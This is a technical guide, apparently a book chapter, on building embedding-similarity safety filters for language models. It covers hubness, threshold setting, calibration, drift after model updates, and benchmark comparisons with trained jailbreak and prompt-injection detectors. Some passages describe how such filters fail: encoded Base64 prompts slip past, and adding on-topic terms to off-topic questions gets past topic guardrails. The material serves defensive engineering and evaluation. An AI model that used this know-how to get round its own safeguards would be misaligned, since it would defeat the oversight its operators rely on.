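The dot product x · μ is the average cosine of x with the whole collection, so a builder can list the likely hubs by computing each reference's dot product with the average embedding of ordinary traffic.

Centring doesn't remove every hub, however. Real data form clusters, and Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to lie near the average of their own cluster, so subtracting the overall average leaves these hubs in place. Averaged references may also become hubs, because they lie near the middle of a cluster by design.

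### How common hubs are in text embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen measured four pretrained sentence-embedding models on three collections of texts. They then classified each text by the labels of its nearest neighbours, before and after a correction. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts, the results were:

| Model | Skewness before | Skewness after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
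| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 29.5% | 27.2% |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 32.2% | 29.6% |

The correction removed 7% to 9% of the errors. On the other two collections, news stories and Yahoo Answers questions, the skewness started at only about 2, and the correction lowered the error rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The same model can therefore have many hubs on one kind of text and few on another.

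Some of the largest hubs in 20 Newsgroups were among its 268 blank posts, which are empty or contain only spaces and line breaks. Ten of these had counts above 100, and 252 had a count of zero. This is probably because identical texts have identical embeddings. Each blank post has 267 equally close neighbours but only ten places on its list, and the search software probably filled those places with the same ten posts every time. Duplicates alone can therefore create hubs and anti-hubs.

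These empty posts also complicate the results. The correction first reshapes the values at each position into a normal distribution and rescales the vectors to unit length, then applies mutual proximity, explained below. The first step alone cut the skewness to between 2.2 and 2.5 but barely changed the error rate. Mutual proximity alone left the large hubs in place and raised the skewness to between 11 and 16, but produced nearly all of the reduction in errors. The skewness seems to have come from the few huge hubs, and most of the errors from milder imbalances among ordinary posts. A builder should delete empty texts and duplicates before measuring anything, and shouldn't judge a correction by skewness alone.

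Newer models have the problem too. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) counted how often searches returned each document, using 27 models that included Qwen3 embeddings and commercial services from Google and OpenAI. On ten of eleven datasets, models built on text-generating language models spread their results across documents more unequally than the other models did. Some of this inequality is legitimate, because some documents are relevant to more queries than others.

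In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case. They ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten results for each. With an ordinary mean-pooled encoder they had trained for comparison, the skewness was 71, and 74% of the passages never appeared. The top-ten lists had only 69,800 places in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be missing, and random choice would have left out about half. In a separate test on product manuals, the GTE model returned the same generic pages for every query. A fault in the set-up might explain such an extreme result, but it still illustrates the kind of hub to look for, a vague, general text that matches everything.

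### What a hub does to a filter

No published test seems to measure hubs in a safety filter, so we can only infer their effect there from results in search and classification. A harmful reference that is a hub should score high against many unrelated inputs, causing the filter to block some of them. An anti-hub should add little coverage.

Hubs matter somewhat less when a filter blocks only inputs that score above a threshold. A list of the k nearest neighbours always has k entries, even if nothing is close, whereas a filter with a threshold can find no match. A reference could be the nearest match for thousands of harmless inputs and block none of them if they all score 0.5 and the threshold is higher. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not occur at all when two items count as neighbours only within a fixed distance.

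Even with a fixed threshold, some references can wrongly block far more harmless inputs than others. Suppose two references have average cosines of 0.45 and 0.55 with harmless inputs, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.75, the first wrongly blocks about 9 harmless inputs in 100,000 and the second about 620. For a filter, we should therefore count how often each reference's scores exceed the threshold and treat N_k only as a warning sign.

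### Corrections

The usual corrections compare a match's cosine with what is normal for both items. For example, suppose an input x has a cosine of 0.78 with a hub h and 0.74 with an ordinary reference r, and the builder has a sample of 1,000 ordinary texts.

**Mutual proximity.** Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, introduced this method. In its simpler version, it works as follows:

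1. Find the share of sample texts that are further from x than the reference is.
2. Find the share of sample texts that are further from the reference than x is.
3. Multiply the two shares.

Suppose the shares for h are 0.99 and 0.85, where the second is lower because 150 sample texts are closer to h than x is. Suppose the shares for r are 0.98 and 1.00. The product is 0.84 for h and 0.98 for r, so r becomes the better match. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a random sample of about 30 texts is enough to estimate the shares.

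**Local scaling.** This divides the distance between two items by the distances that are typical in their neighbourhoods:

scaled distance = d(x, r) / √(a(x) · a(r))

where a is an item's average distance to its k nearest neighbours. For unit vectors, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos), which gives 0.66 for h and 0.72 for r. If a is 0.63 for x, 0.53 for h and 0.87 for r, the scaled distances are 1.14 and 0.97, and r is again closer.

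**Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS).** Researchers developed this method for translating words. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, describe it in a form that suits a filter, with a stored bank of sample queries:

CSLS(x, r) = 2 cos(x, r) − A(x) − B(r)

A(x) is the average cosine of x with its K closest references, and B(r) is the average cosine of r with its K closest texts in the bank. With A(x) = 0.60, B(h) = 0.86 and B(r) = 0.62, the hub h scores 1.56 − 0.60 − 0.86 = 0.10, and r scores 1.48 − 0.60 − 0.62 = 0.26.

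CSLS needs a change before a filter can use it. A(x) doesn't affect the ranking in a search, because it is the same for every candidate, but in a filter it penalises inputs that resemble many harmful references. An input with a cosine of 0.90 with r and nine other references would score 1.80 − 0.90 − 0.62 = 0.28 against r. An input with a cosine of 0.80 with r and 0.40 with the other nine would score 1.60 − 0.44 − 0.62 = 0.54, although it is the weaker match. Mutual proximity and local scaling can have a similar effect because they also depend on the input's surroundings.

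Leaving out A(x) solves this. The filter can block an input when cos(x, r) − B(r) exceeds a fixed margin, which gives each reference its own threshold. With a margin of 0.10, h would need a cosine of 0.96 and r a cosine of 0.72. The operator can compute every B(r) in advance, so this adds almost no computation per input. But it is an adaptation, and the builder has to test it.

There is good evidence that corrections help where hubs are common. Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity and local scaling on 30 datasets. Mutual proximity reduced the average skewness from 2.5 to 0.3, and local scaling reduced it to 0.9. Neither method made classification significantly worse on any dataset, and nearly all the significant gains came from the 13 datasets with a skewness above 1.4. On a collection of tweets with a skewness of 14.6, accuracy rose from 27% to 51% with mutual proximity and 53%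 with local scaling. The text datasets used word counts rather than embeddings, so the gains on embeddings may differ in size. Nielsen and Hansen suggest correcting embeddings when the skewness is above 3 and suspect that below this level a correction can do more harm than good.

The choice of texts for the bank matters as much as the correction formula. Bogolin and colleagues found that several methods, including CSLS, made search worse than no correction when the bank didn't cover the same range of content as the stored items. For a filter, the bank should include everyday traffic and harmless texts on the same topics as the harmful references. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that lowered skewness further than an earlier one in matching text with images and videos.

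### Auditing the references

A builder can find the troublesome references directly, without computing N_k:

1. Delete empty texts and duplicates from the reference set.
2. Run a large harmless sample, such as 100,000 ordinary inputs, through the filter. For each input, record every reference above the threshold as well as the best match.
3. Do the same with a few thousand harmful inputs that are not in the reference set.
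4. For each reference, count the inputs it matched and the inputs that no other reference matched.
5. Read the references with the most harmless matches, together with some of the inputs they blocked.
6. Read the references that matched nothing in either sample.

Here are invented results for four references, with 100,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful inputs:

| Reference | Harmless matches | Harmless, no other match | Harmful matches | Harmful, no other match |
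|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 380 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 65 | 12 | 140 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting A would remove 380 false positives, or 0.38% of harmless traffic, without letting through any more of the harmful inputs in the sample. Deleting B would let 31 harmful inputs through to spare 12 harmless ones, so it would be better to raise B's threshold or add a few harmless references near its false positives. C works as intended.

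D may be useless, or it may catch a rare attack that the sample doesn't contain. Someone should check whether its text is garbled, cut off or missing its prefix. If the text is sound and the harm is serious, keeping it has little downside. It isn't a concern merely because it blocks no harmless inputs in the sample. A filter with 13,811 references and a false-positive rate of 1% blocks 1,000 of 100,000 harmless inputs, so more than 12,800 of its references can't be the best match for any blocked input.

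To see how concentrated the problem is, the builder can divide the average number of harmless matches for the top 1% of references by the average for all references. This ratio comes from *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models. If the ratio is 60, the top 1% account for 60% of all harmless matches, and reading a few dozen texts may fix most of the problem. If it is 3, the false positives are spread widely, and the remedy is a correction, a higher threshold or a different model.

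The builder should then measure recall and the false-positive rate on fresh samples, because deleting the references that did worst on one sample makes the results on that sample look too good. A reference that matched none of 100,000 sampled harmless inputs could still block up to about 3 in every 100,000.

New references need the same check before they go live. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) describes a version for search systems, designed to catch hubs that attackers create. It measures the share of sample queries for which a new document would enter the top k results, and quarantines the document if that share exceeds a limit set using natural documents. A filter's operator can instead count how many stored harmless inputs a new reference would block at the current threshold, and have someone read the reference if the count is unusually high.

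## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

A threshold is valid only for the embedding model, reference set and traffic the operator measured it on. When any of these changes, the same threshold can block several times as many harmless inputs or let through most of the harmful ones.

### Why a threshold can't be copied

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. But a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base. People had rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

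Even models from the same company can differ this much. In a forum post, *Why are similarity scores lower with text-embedding-3-small?*, an OpenAI customer reports using a threshold of 0.2 for that model, after using 0.7 with the older text-embedding-ada-002. The two models also ranked some texts differently, so no threshold could reproduce the old decisions exactly. A blog post, *Embeddings similarity threshold*, illustrates the general drop in scores with five words, including "apple" and "Jamaica", whose average cosine was about 0.85 with the older model and 0.43 with the newer ones.

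A threshold set on one kind of traffic can also fail on another. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in data a language model will process. They set each threshold on requests from applications, then ran harmless chatbot conversations through the detectors. For a detector trained without conversations, a threshold that blocked 0.05% of harmless application requests blocked 0.32% of harmless conversations. Adding conversations to the training data reduced this to 0.06%. A similarity filter has no such training, so its operator has to test it on each kind of traffic separately.

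### The size of the reference set

Each reference is another chance of a false positive, like each window of a long text, so the same formula applies. If N references each match a harmless text with probability q, the filter blocks this share of harmless texts:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* uses this formula for face recognition, where a system compares one photograph with a gallery of N people. When the result is small, it is close to N × q. With 10,000 references that each match one in a million harmless texts, the filter blocks about 1% of harmless texts, and doubling the number of references raises that to about 2%.

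Adding references means raising the threshold to keep the rate at 1%, though often only slightly. Suppose a reference's cosines with harmless texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08. At a threshold of 0.680, one harmless text in a million would match that reference. Doubling the number of references would require a threshold of 0.691, and increasing it tenfold would require 0.716.

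As with windows, the matches are seldom independent, so the true rate is usually lower than the formula gives. The rate can also differ a lot between groups of users, so it can be acceptable overall but high for people who work on a sensitive subject. NIST extends the formula to cover such differences by adding up the match rates for each group in the gallery. Suppose 1,000 of a filter's 10,000 references concern chemical weapons. Each of these has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a chemistry student's question, and each of the other 9,000 has a 1 in 10 million chance. The filter then blocks about 1.1% of the student's questions. If all 10,000 references have a 1 in 10 million chance of matching a cooking question, the filter blocks about 0.1% of cooking questions.

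*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) measured how gallery size affects the similarity of face embeddings. The average cosine between a suspect's photograph and the closest photograph of someone else was 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 with 5,000 images and 0.406 with 24,000. The sample was small, and text embeddings may behave differently, but filter operators should expect the same trend as their reference set grows.

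### Reading off the threshold

The threshold should come from the application's own harmless traffic:

1. Collect a large sample of harmless inputs, such as 50,000 from the past month, and process them exactly as the live filter would.
2. Record the score on which the filter would base its decision for each input.
3. Decide what share of harmless inputs the filter may block, such as 0.5%.
4. Sort the scores from highest to lowest. Since 0.5% of 50,000 is 250, set the threshold to the 251st score. The filter then blocks the 250 inputs that score higher.
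5. Run labelled harmful inputs through the filter and record its recall. None of them should be in the reference set.
6. Check the false-positive rate on a second harmless sample, preferably from a later week.

If recall is too low, lowering the threshold would break the limit from step 3, so the builder has to either improve the score or knowingly accept more false positives.

The sample of harmless inputs must be large because only its highest scores determine the threshold. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. If it blocks 100 of 10,000, the range is 0.8% to 1.2%. A reasonable rule is to collect enough inputs to expect about 100 false positives, which means 10,000 inputs for a target rate of 1% and 100,000 for a target of 0.1%.

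Someone should also read the highest-scoring inputs and remove the harmful ones, because ordinary traffic contains some. Suppose the target false positive rate is 0.1%, and 80 of the 100 highest scores in a sample of 100,000 belong to harmful inputs that nobody removed. A threshold that blocks those 100 inputs would block only 20 harmless ones, or about 0.02%. The threshold would be higher than the target requires, and the classifier would miss harmful inputs that a lower threshold could have caught.

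Jacob and colleagues chose thresholds from target false-positive rates in a similar way. Their best detector caught 94.8% of injections at a false-positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. Meta's PromptGuard, an existing detector, blocked 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering that rate to 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which cut recall from 22.8% to 12.8%. Another detector, InjecGuard, had a lower AUC than PromptGuard (0.765 against 0.874) but caught more injections at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4% against 12.8%). Jacob and colleagues set these thresholds on the same data they used for the final evaluation. They later recommended using separate data, since an operator can't tune a threshold on inputs that haven't arrived.

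### When harmful inputs are rare

Most of the inputs a filter blocks can be harmless even if the filter seldom makes mistakes. Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Out of a million inputs:

- 1,000 are harmful, and the filter blocks 900 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the filter blocks 9,990 of them.

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocked inputs are harmful, or about 8%. In general, if h is the harmful share of all inputs, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, the harmful share of blocked inputs is

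hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

Some kinds of sensitive input are rarer than one in 1,000. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that 0.05% of messages indicate suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are messages that need a careful answer rather than a block, but a system that looks for them faces the same arithmetic. With recall held at 90%, the share of flagged inputs that are correct is:

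| Share of inputs to be found | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 8% | 47% |

Recall falls as the threshold rises. If one input in 1,000 were an injection, lowering the false-positive rate of Jacob and colleagues' best detector from 1% to 0.1% would increase the share of flagged inputs that are injections from 9% to 40%. But the detector would then miss 35% of the injections instead of 5%.

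This problem often doesn't show up in test sets because they contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless inputs. If half the inputs in a test set are harmful, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, about 99% of the inputs it blocks will be harmful.

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what happens to flagged inputs. A rate of 1% may be acceptable if they go to a slower, more accurate model, which would process only about 1.1% of the traffic in the example. If the filter refuses the input outright or reports the user, the rate should be far lower.

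### Calibrating the scores

Calibration translates a model's cosines into a scale with a fixed meaning. Tacheny fitted an increasing function for each of the six models, using 5,749 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. The simplest was the sigmoid

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the cosine and a and b are numbers chosen to bring g(s) as close as possible to the human ratings. With a = 12 and b = −9.6, for example, cosines of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. Tacheny also tried a more flexible curve and a step function, with nearly the same results. One practical difference is that the sigmoid can't reach 1. None of its calibrated scores on the test pairs reached 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nothing.

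Calibration made the models much easier to compare. Before calibration, 29% to 73% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high, depending on the model. After calibration, 79% to 86% did. The average difference between two models' scores for the same pair fell from 0.18 to less than 0.08.

However, calibration with an increasing function g can't improve the ranking, because an input with a higher cosine also gets a higher calibrated score. A filter that blocks calibrated scores above g(τ) therefore blocks the same inputs as one that blocks cosines above τ, with the same recall and false-positive rate. The order can change only if different inputs get different functions, such as one for short texts and another for long ones. Using separate thresholds for these groups can similarly change which inputs are blocked.

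A calibrated scale also depends on the judgements used to calibrate it. When Tacheny applied the same functions to SICK-R, a dataset whose raters had scored how related the sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the average gap between scores and ratings rose from 0.04 before calibration to 0.11 afterwards. The models' scores remained close to one another, so calibration still helped with comparing models.

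Similarity ratings are a poor target for a safety filter because a victim's question about phone tracking can be very similar to a stalker's. A builder can instead fit the function to harmful and harmless labels, which turns each cosine into an estimated probability of harm. This estimate is valid only for the mix of inputs used to fit it. If half of those inputs were harmful, an estimate of 90% falls to about 0.9% in traffic where one input in 1,000 is harmful.

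A cosine score is often more useful when converted to the share of harmless traffic that scores at least as high. A value of 0.4% then means that four in 1,000 harmless inputs score at least this high, so the operator can use the tolerated false-positive rate as the threshold. The threshold keeps its meaning when the embedding model changes, as long as the operator rescores the harmless sample.

### Simulated drift

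Updating the embedding model changes the embeddings, which is known as embedding drift. To study its effect on a trained classifier, Sahoo and colleagues trained logistic regression on the embeddings of 7,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and then altered the test embeddings to imitate an update. The AUC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so an operator who monitored only confidence might not have noticed the drop in AUC. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the classifier should be retrained after every model update.

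In their abstract, they say that about 1° of drift is enough for this collapse, but their formulas don't support that figure. In the main simulation, they add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1, then rescale the result to length 1. The noise vector has a length of about σ√896, which is 0.60 for σ = 0.02. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost at a right angle to the embedding, so the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan(0.60), or 31°. At σ = 0.028, where the measured AUC was 0.50, the angle is about 40°.

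The paper's explanation of the collapse also has a gap. The paper calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and treats about 3 as the ratio below which classification falls to chance. This ratio compares squared sizes, so the classifier's score would be √2.79 ≈ 1.67 times the standard deviation of the noise. Normally distributed noise of that size would reverse only about 5% of decisions. The collapse may still be real if the classifier's actual scores were much closer to its decision boundary than this calculation assumes.

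Another of the simulations adds the same small vector, σv, to every embedding. At σ = 0.02, this does give an angle of about 1°. But it adds the same amount, σ(w · v), to every score of a linear classifier with weights w, so the order of the scores stays the same. Rescaling to length 1 changes the order only slightly, because the shifted embeddings' lengths typically differ by less than 0.1%. A fixed threshold could fail, since all the scores shift together, but the AUC should barely change. Sahoo and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.46 to 0.52 for every kind of drift at its largest setting, so their code may not match the published formula.

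The experiment shows that heavy random noise can defeat a trained classifier without making it much less confident, but not that a 1° change would do so or that real updates resemble random noise. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the actual size of drift as an open question. They didn't test a similarity filter. If noise of σ = 0.02 were added to the incoming embeddings but not to the stored references, the cosines between them would shrink to about 86% of their former values. An input that used to score 0.85 would then score about 0.73, and a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would miss it.

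### Drift between real model versions

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured drift between real versions of a model. Tsatsos trained logistic regression classifiers on the hidden states of four language models to recognise harmful prompts. He then applied each classifier, unchanged, to two successors of its model: a chat version and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

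The embeddings moved a long way in an early run. A prompt's hidden states in the original and reasoning versions of a model had an average cosine of 0.79 to 0.96, depending on the model, which is comparable to the 0.86 that random noise of σ = 0.02 produces. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. Real updates seem to move related prompts together, so harmful and harmless prompts stay separable, whereas random noise moves each prompt differently.

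The threshold was less stable than the ranking. At the default threshold, the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench when reading the original models, and 38% to 68% when reading the reasoning versions. An operator who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase.

The amount of drift was also a poor predictor of how much the filter's performance degraded. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUC. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether hidden-state drift, among other signals, could predict that a new version would answer a particular question worse, and found that none did so universally. An operator therefore has to test the filter itself instead of inferring its performance from how far the embeddings moved.

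These successors kept the original model's architecture and started from its weights. Two separately trained embedding models need not have any directions in common, so cosines between one model's embeddings and the other's are meaningless. The embeddings may also differ in their number of dimensions, as with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (384) and all-mpnet-base-v2 (768).

### When the surrounding code changes

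Scores can also shift when the model stays the same. The vLLM project's router uses text and image embeddings to decide which language model should answer a request. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) reports that, in a test of its image embeddings, the router matched nine of 11 pictures to the wrong subject area. The same embedding model worked correctly in its original software, though the developers had first suspected that it was weak. For one passport picture, the cosine with the right description was 0.72 in the original software and 0.16 in the router's own code.

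The router's code pooled the vectors incorrectly, left out a normalisation step and resized images differently. The developers found these faults by running the same images through both versions and comparing the embeddings after each stage. After the fixes, the two versions' embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995 on all 20 test images.

The repair then made the router's thresholds obsolete. The project had set them between 0.04 and 0.17 using the faulty embeddings, and the corrected scores fell in a different range. vLLM's *image-routing.yaml thresholds need recalibration after the encoder-correctness fixes* (2026) calls for new measurements, a comparison of errors before and after, and a record of the code version used. An operator should likewise treat a new software library, image resizer or text-cleaning rule as an update, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

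### What to do after an update

The operator can detect unannounced changes by storing the embeddings of a few dozen fixed inputs and recomputing them every day. If nothing has changed, each new embedding should have a cosine very close to 1 with the stored one. A drop to 0.99 deserves investigation. The check is especially useful for a commercial embedding service, whose software the operator can't inspect.

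After any change, the operator should:

1. Embed every reference again from its original text, and never mix old and new embeddings.
2. Compute any average, removed components and per-reference margins again.
3. Run the harmless sample through the new version and read off a new threshold.
4. Measure recall on labelled harmful inputs, using both a fixed set for comparison with earlier versions and a fresh set that reflects current traffic.
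5. Compare the old and new decisions on each input in the fixed set, and read those that changed.
6. Record the threshold together with the versions of the model, code and reference set, and keep the old version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

Step 5 matters because two versions with equal error rates can still make different decisions on many inputs. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of inputs on which two versions disagree. Suppose the old and new versions each block 100 of 10,000 harmless inputs, but have only 60 of those blocked inputs in common. Both have a false-positive rate of 1%, but 80 decisions have changed, or 0.8%. Some changes may be improvements, so someone has to review them.

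Re-embedding a huge collection can be expensive. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes training a small function on texts that both the old and new models have embedded, to convert new embeddings into the old model's form. The simplest version is a rotation. In searches of a million texts, functions trained on 20,000 pairs recovered 95% to 99% of the results that full re-embedding would have given. Vejendla also reports that unconverted embeddings recovered 59% to 72%, which is implausibly high for two separately trained models whose embeddings have different numbers of values.

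A similarity filter rarely needs such a converter. Re-embedding a reference set of 13,811 prompts is a small job, and a converter that works well for search may still shift scores near the threshold. A converter might help if the operator had to delete the original harmful texts and kept only their embeddings, but the operator would still have to set the threshold again using converted embeddings.

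## Testing on unseen sources and against trained classifiers

The same similarity filter can catch nine in ten harmful prompts from one dataset but only one in thirty from another. A builder therefore has to test it on unseen sources, meaning datasets that weren't used to build or tune it. The builder should also train a classifier on the same embeddings and compare its results with the filter's. Without that comparison, the builder wouldn't know whether a poor result came from the cosine rule or from the examples.

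### One similarity filter on four benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from Alanova and colleagues, whose filter uses only a prompt's highest cosine similarity to a stored jailbreak prompt. The stored prompts are all in English. To test whether the filter would also catch jailbreaks in other languages, the researchers translated the test prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation systems for each, and embedded everything with the multilingual model BGE-M3.

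The first of their four benchmarks comes from the dataset that supplied the references. The second, safe-guard-prompt-injection, consists mostly of attacks that follow familiar templates. The other two are more varied. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and Aegis 2.0 covers many kinds of unsafe content. In the table, recall is at a false-positive rate of about 1% or less, and the ranges cover the six translated versions:

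| Benchmark | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall, English | Recall, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References' own source | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-guard | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Some of the AUCs are uncertain because the paper gives different values elsewhere (0.977 to 0.991 for the translated safe-guard prompts and 0.719 for JailbreakBench in English). In both versions, the filter works on templated attacks but does little better than guessing on Aegis, where guessing would catch 1% of unsafe prompts at the same false-positive rate.

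The filter did much worse on the references' own source than on safe-guard, so distance from the references doesn't explain everything. The safe prompts seem to account for most of the difference. On prompts translated into Chinese with Google Translate, the filter caught 78.5% of the unsafe prompts from the references' source at a threshold of 0.677, and 76.8% of those from safe-guard at 0.700. But it blocked 36.4% of the safe prompts from the references' source and only 0.2% of those from safe-guard. An AUC of 0.99 can therefore mean that a benchmark's safe prompts are easy to tell from its unsafe ones.

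In English, keeping false positives near 1% required a threshold of 0.60 on safe-guard and 0.78 or 0.79 on the other three benchmarks. Alanova and colleagues propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and say it keeps false positives low in most settings, but their results don't support this. On the source the references came from, thresholds of 0.665 to 0.725 blocked between 25.5% and 36.5% of safe prompts in six of the seven language versions, and a lower threshold would block at least as many.

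The researchers also sent the prompts to three chatbots and counted how many jailbreaks worked with and without the filter. On average, the filter removed 96% of successful jailbreaks on the references' own source, 50% on safe-guard, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis. The 96% figure looks impossible for a filter with a recall of about 25%, so it must come from a much looser threshold. In one of the Russian tests, the five jailbreaks that still worked made up 62.5% of the unsafe prompts that passed the filter, which means only 8 of 500 passed, a recall of 98%. In English, the filter reached that recall on this benchmark only when it also blocked 80% of safe prompts.

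Adding references didn't solve the problem, because going from a quarter of the reference set to all of it raised English recall on the first benchmark by about 3 percentage points and the false-positive rate by about 17. Changing the embedding model mattered more in some cases. On one set of Chinese translations, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% of unsafe prompts at the 1% limit and multilingual-e5-large caught 4.8%, although their AUCs were closer, at 0.781 and 0.733. On Aegis, none of the three models tested caught more than 7.3% in any language.

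Alanova and colleagues didn't train a classifier on these embeddings, so their study can't show how much of the failure is due to the cosine rule.

### Similarity rules and trained classifiers on the same embeddings

*Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), the study behind NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, is an early comparison of cosine similarity with trained classifiers. Galinkin and Sablotny collected 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. One detector was a vector database, which stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to an input. It gave each stored jailbreak a positive score and each harmless prompt a negative one, then averaged the scores of the stored prompts closest to the input by cosine similarity. The other detectors were neural networks and two methods built from decision trees, including random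 forests, in which many trees vote.

They ranked the detectors by F1, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of blocked inputs that are harmful:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The final results cover both kinds of detector for only one embedding model, NV-Embed-v1. The vector database, using the single nearest neighbour, had an F1 of 0.793, missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and blocked 3.1% of harmless prompts. A neural network had an F1 of 0.824, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks and blocked 2.4% of harmless prompts. The trained network's small advantage in F1 came entirely from fewer false positives. A random forest had the best F1, 0.833, but it used embeddings from a different model, Snowflake's, so its score doesn't show which method is better. The forest missed 21.9% of jailbreaks, more than the database, but blocked only 0.9% of harmless prompts.

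The forest's results on other datasets varied widely. Its F1 was 0.960 on JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from internet forums, but JailbreakHub is not an unseen source because it comes from the same research project that supplied most of the training data. On ToxicChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, the forest missed 81.3% of the jailbreaks.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) later compared a larger set of seven classifiers, all using the same BGE embeddings. One was a vote among the five nearest labelled examples. It has no learned weights, but it isn't a pure similarity filter because it uses harmless examples as well as harmful ones. The embeddings have length 1, so the nearest examples by distance are also the nearest by cosine.

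| Classifier | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five nearest neighbours | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| Gradient boosting | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |

Gradient boosting, the best of the seven, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The gap of nearly nine points in recall between the vote and logistic regression overstates the difference between them, because the vote also blocked fewer harmless prompts. The published figures imply that it blocked about 3% of them and logistic regression about 7%. Their AUCs differ by only 0.015.

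These results probably don't come from unseen sources either. The paper describes a test set with harmful prompts from three datasets not used in training, but it also calls the results "in-distribution". Its accuracy, recall and precision figures are consistent only if about 51% of the test prompts were harmful. That matches the whole collection, but the test set described would be 56% harmful. The results most likely come from a random split of the whole collection.

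For encoded prompts, decoding the text mattered more than the choice of classifier. Gradient boosting caught 7% of harmful Base64 prompts before decoding and all 100 after. The paper doesn't give the same comparison for the vote or logistic regression.

In one case from a third comparison, a centroid beat a trained classifier. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, by Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, describes filters for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The filters were meant to refuse questions on other subjects, harmful or not. One filter refused any question whose cosine similarity with the average on-topic question was too low. The other was a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Both used 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic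 questions.

The researchers then added one to five export-control terms to off-topic questions. The table gives the share of 336 such questions that each filter still refused when they contained five terms:

| Embedding model | Centroid | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 100% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 58% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 29% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base | 20% | 57% |
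| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 9% | 68% |

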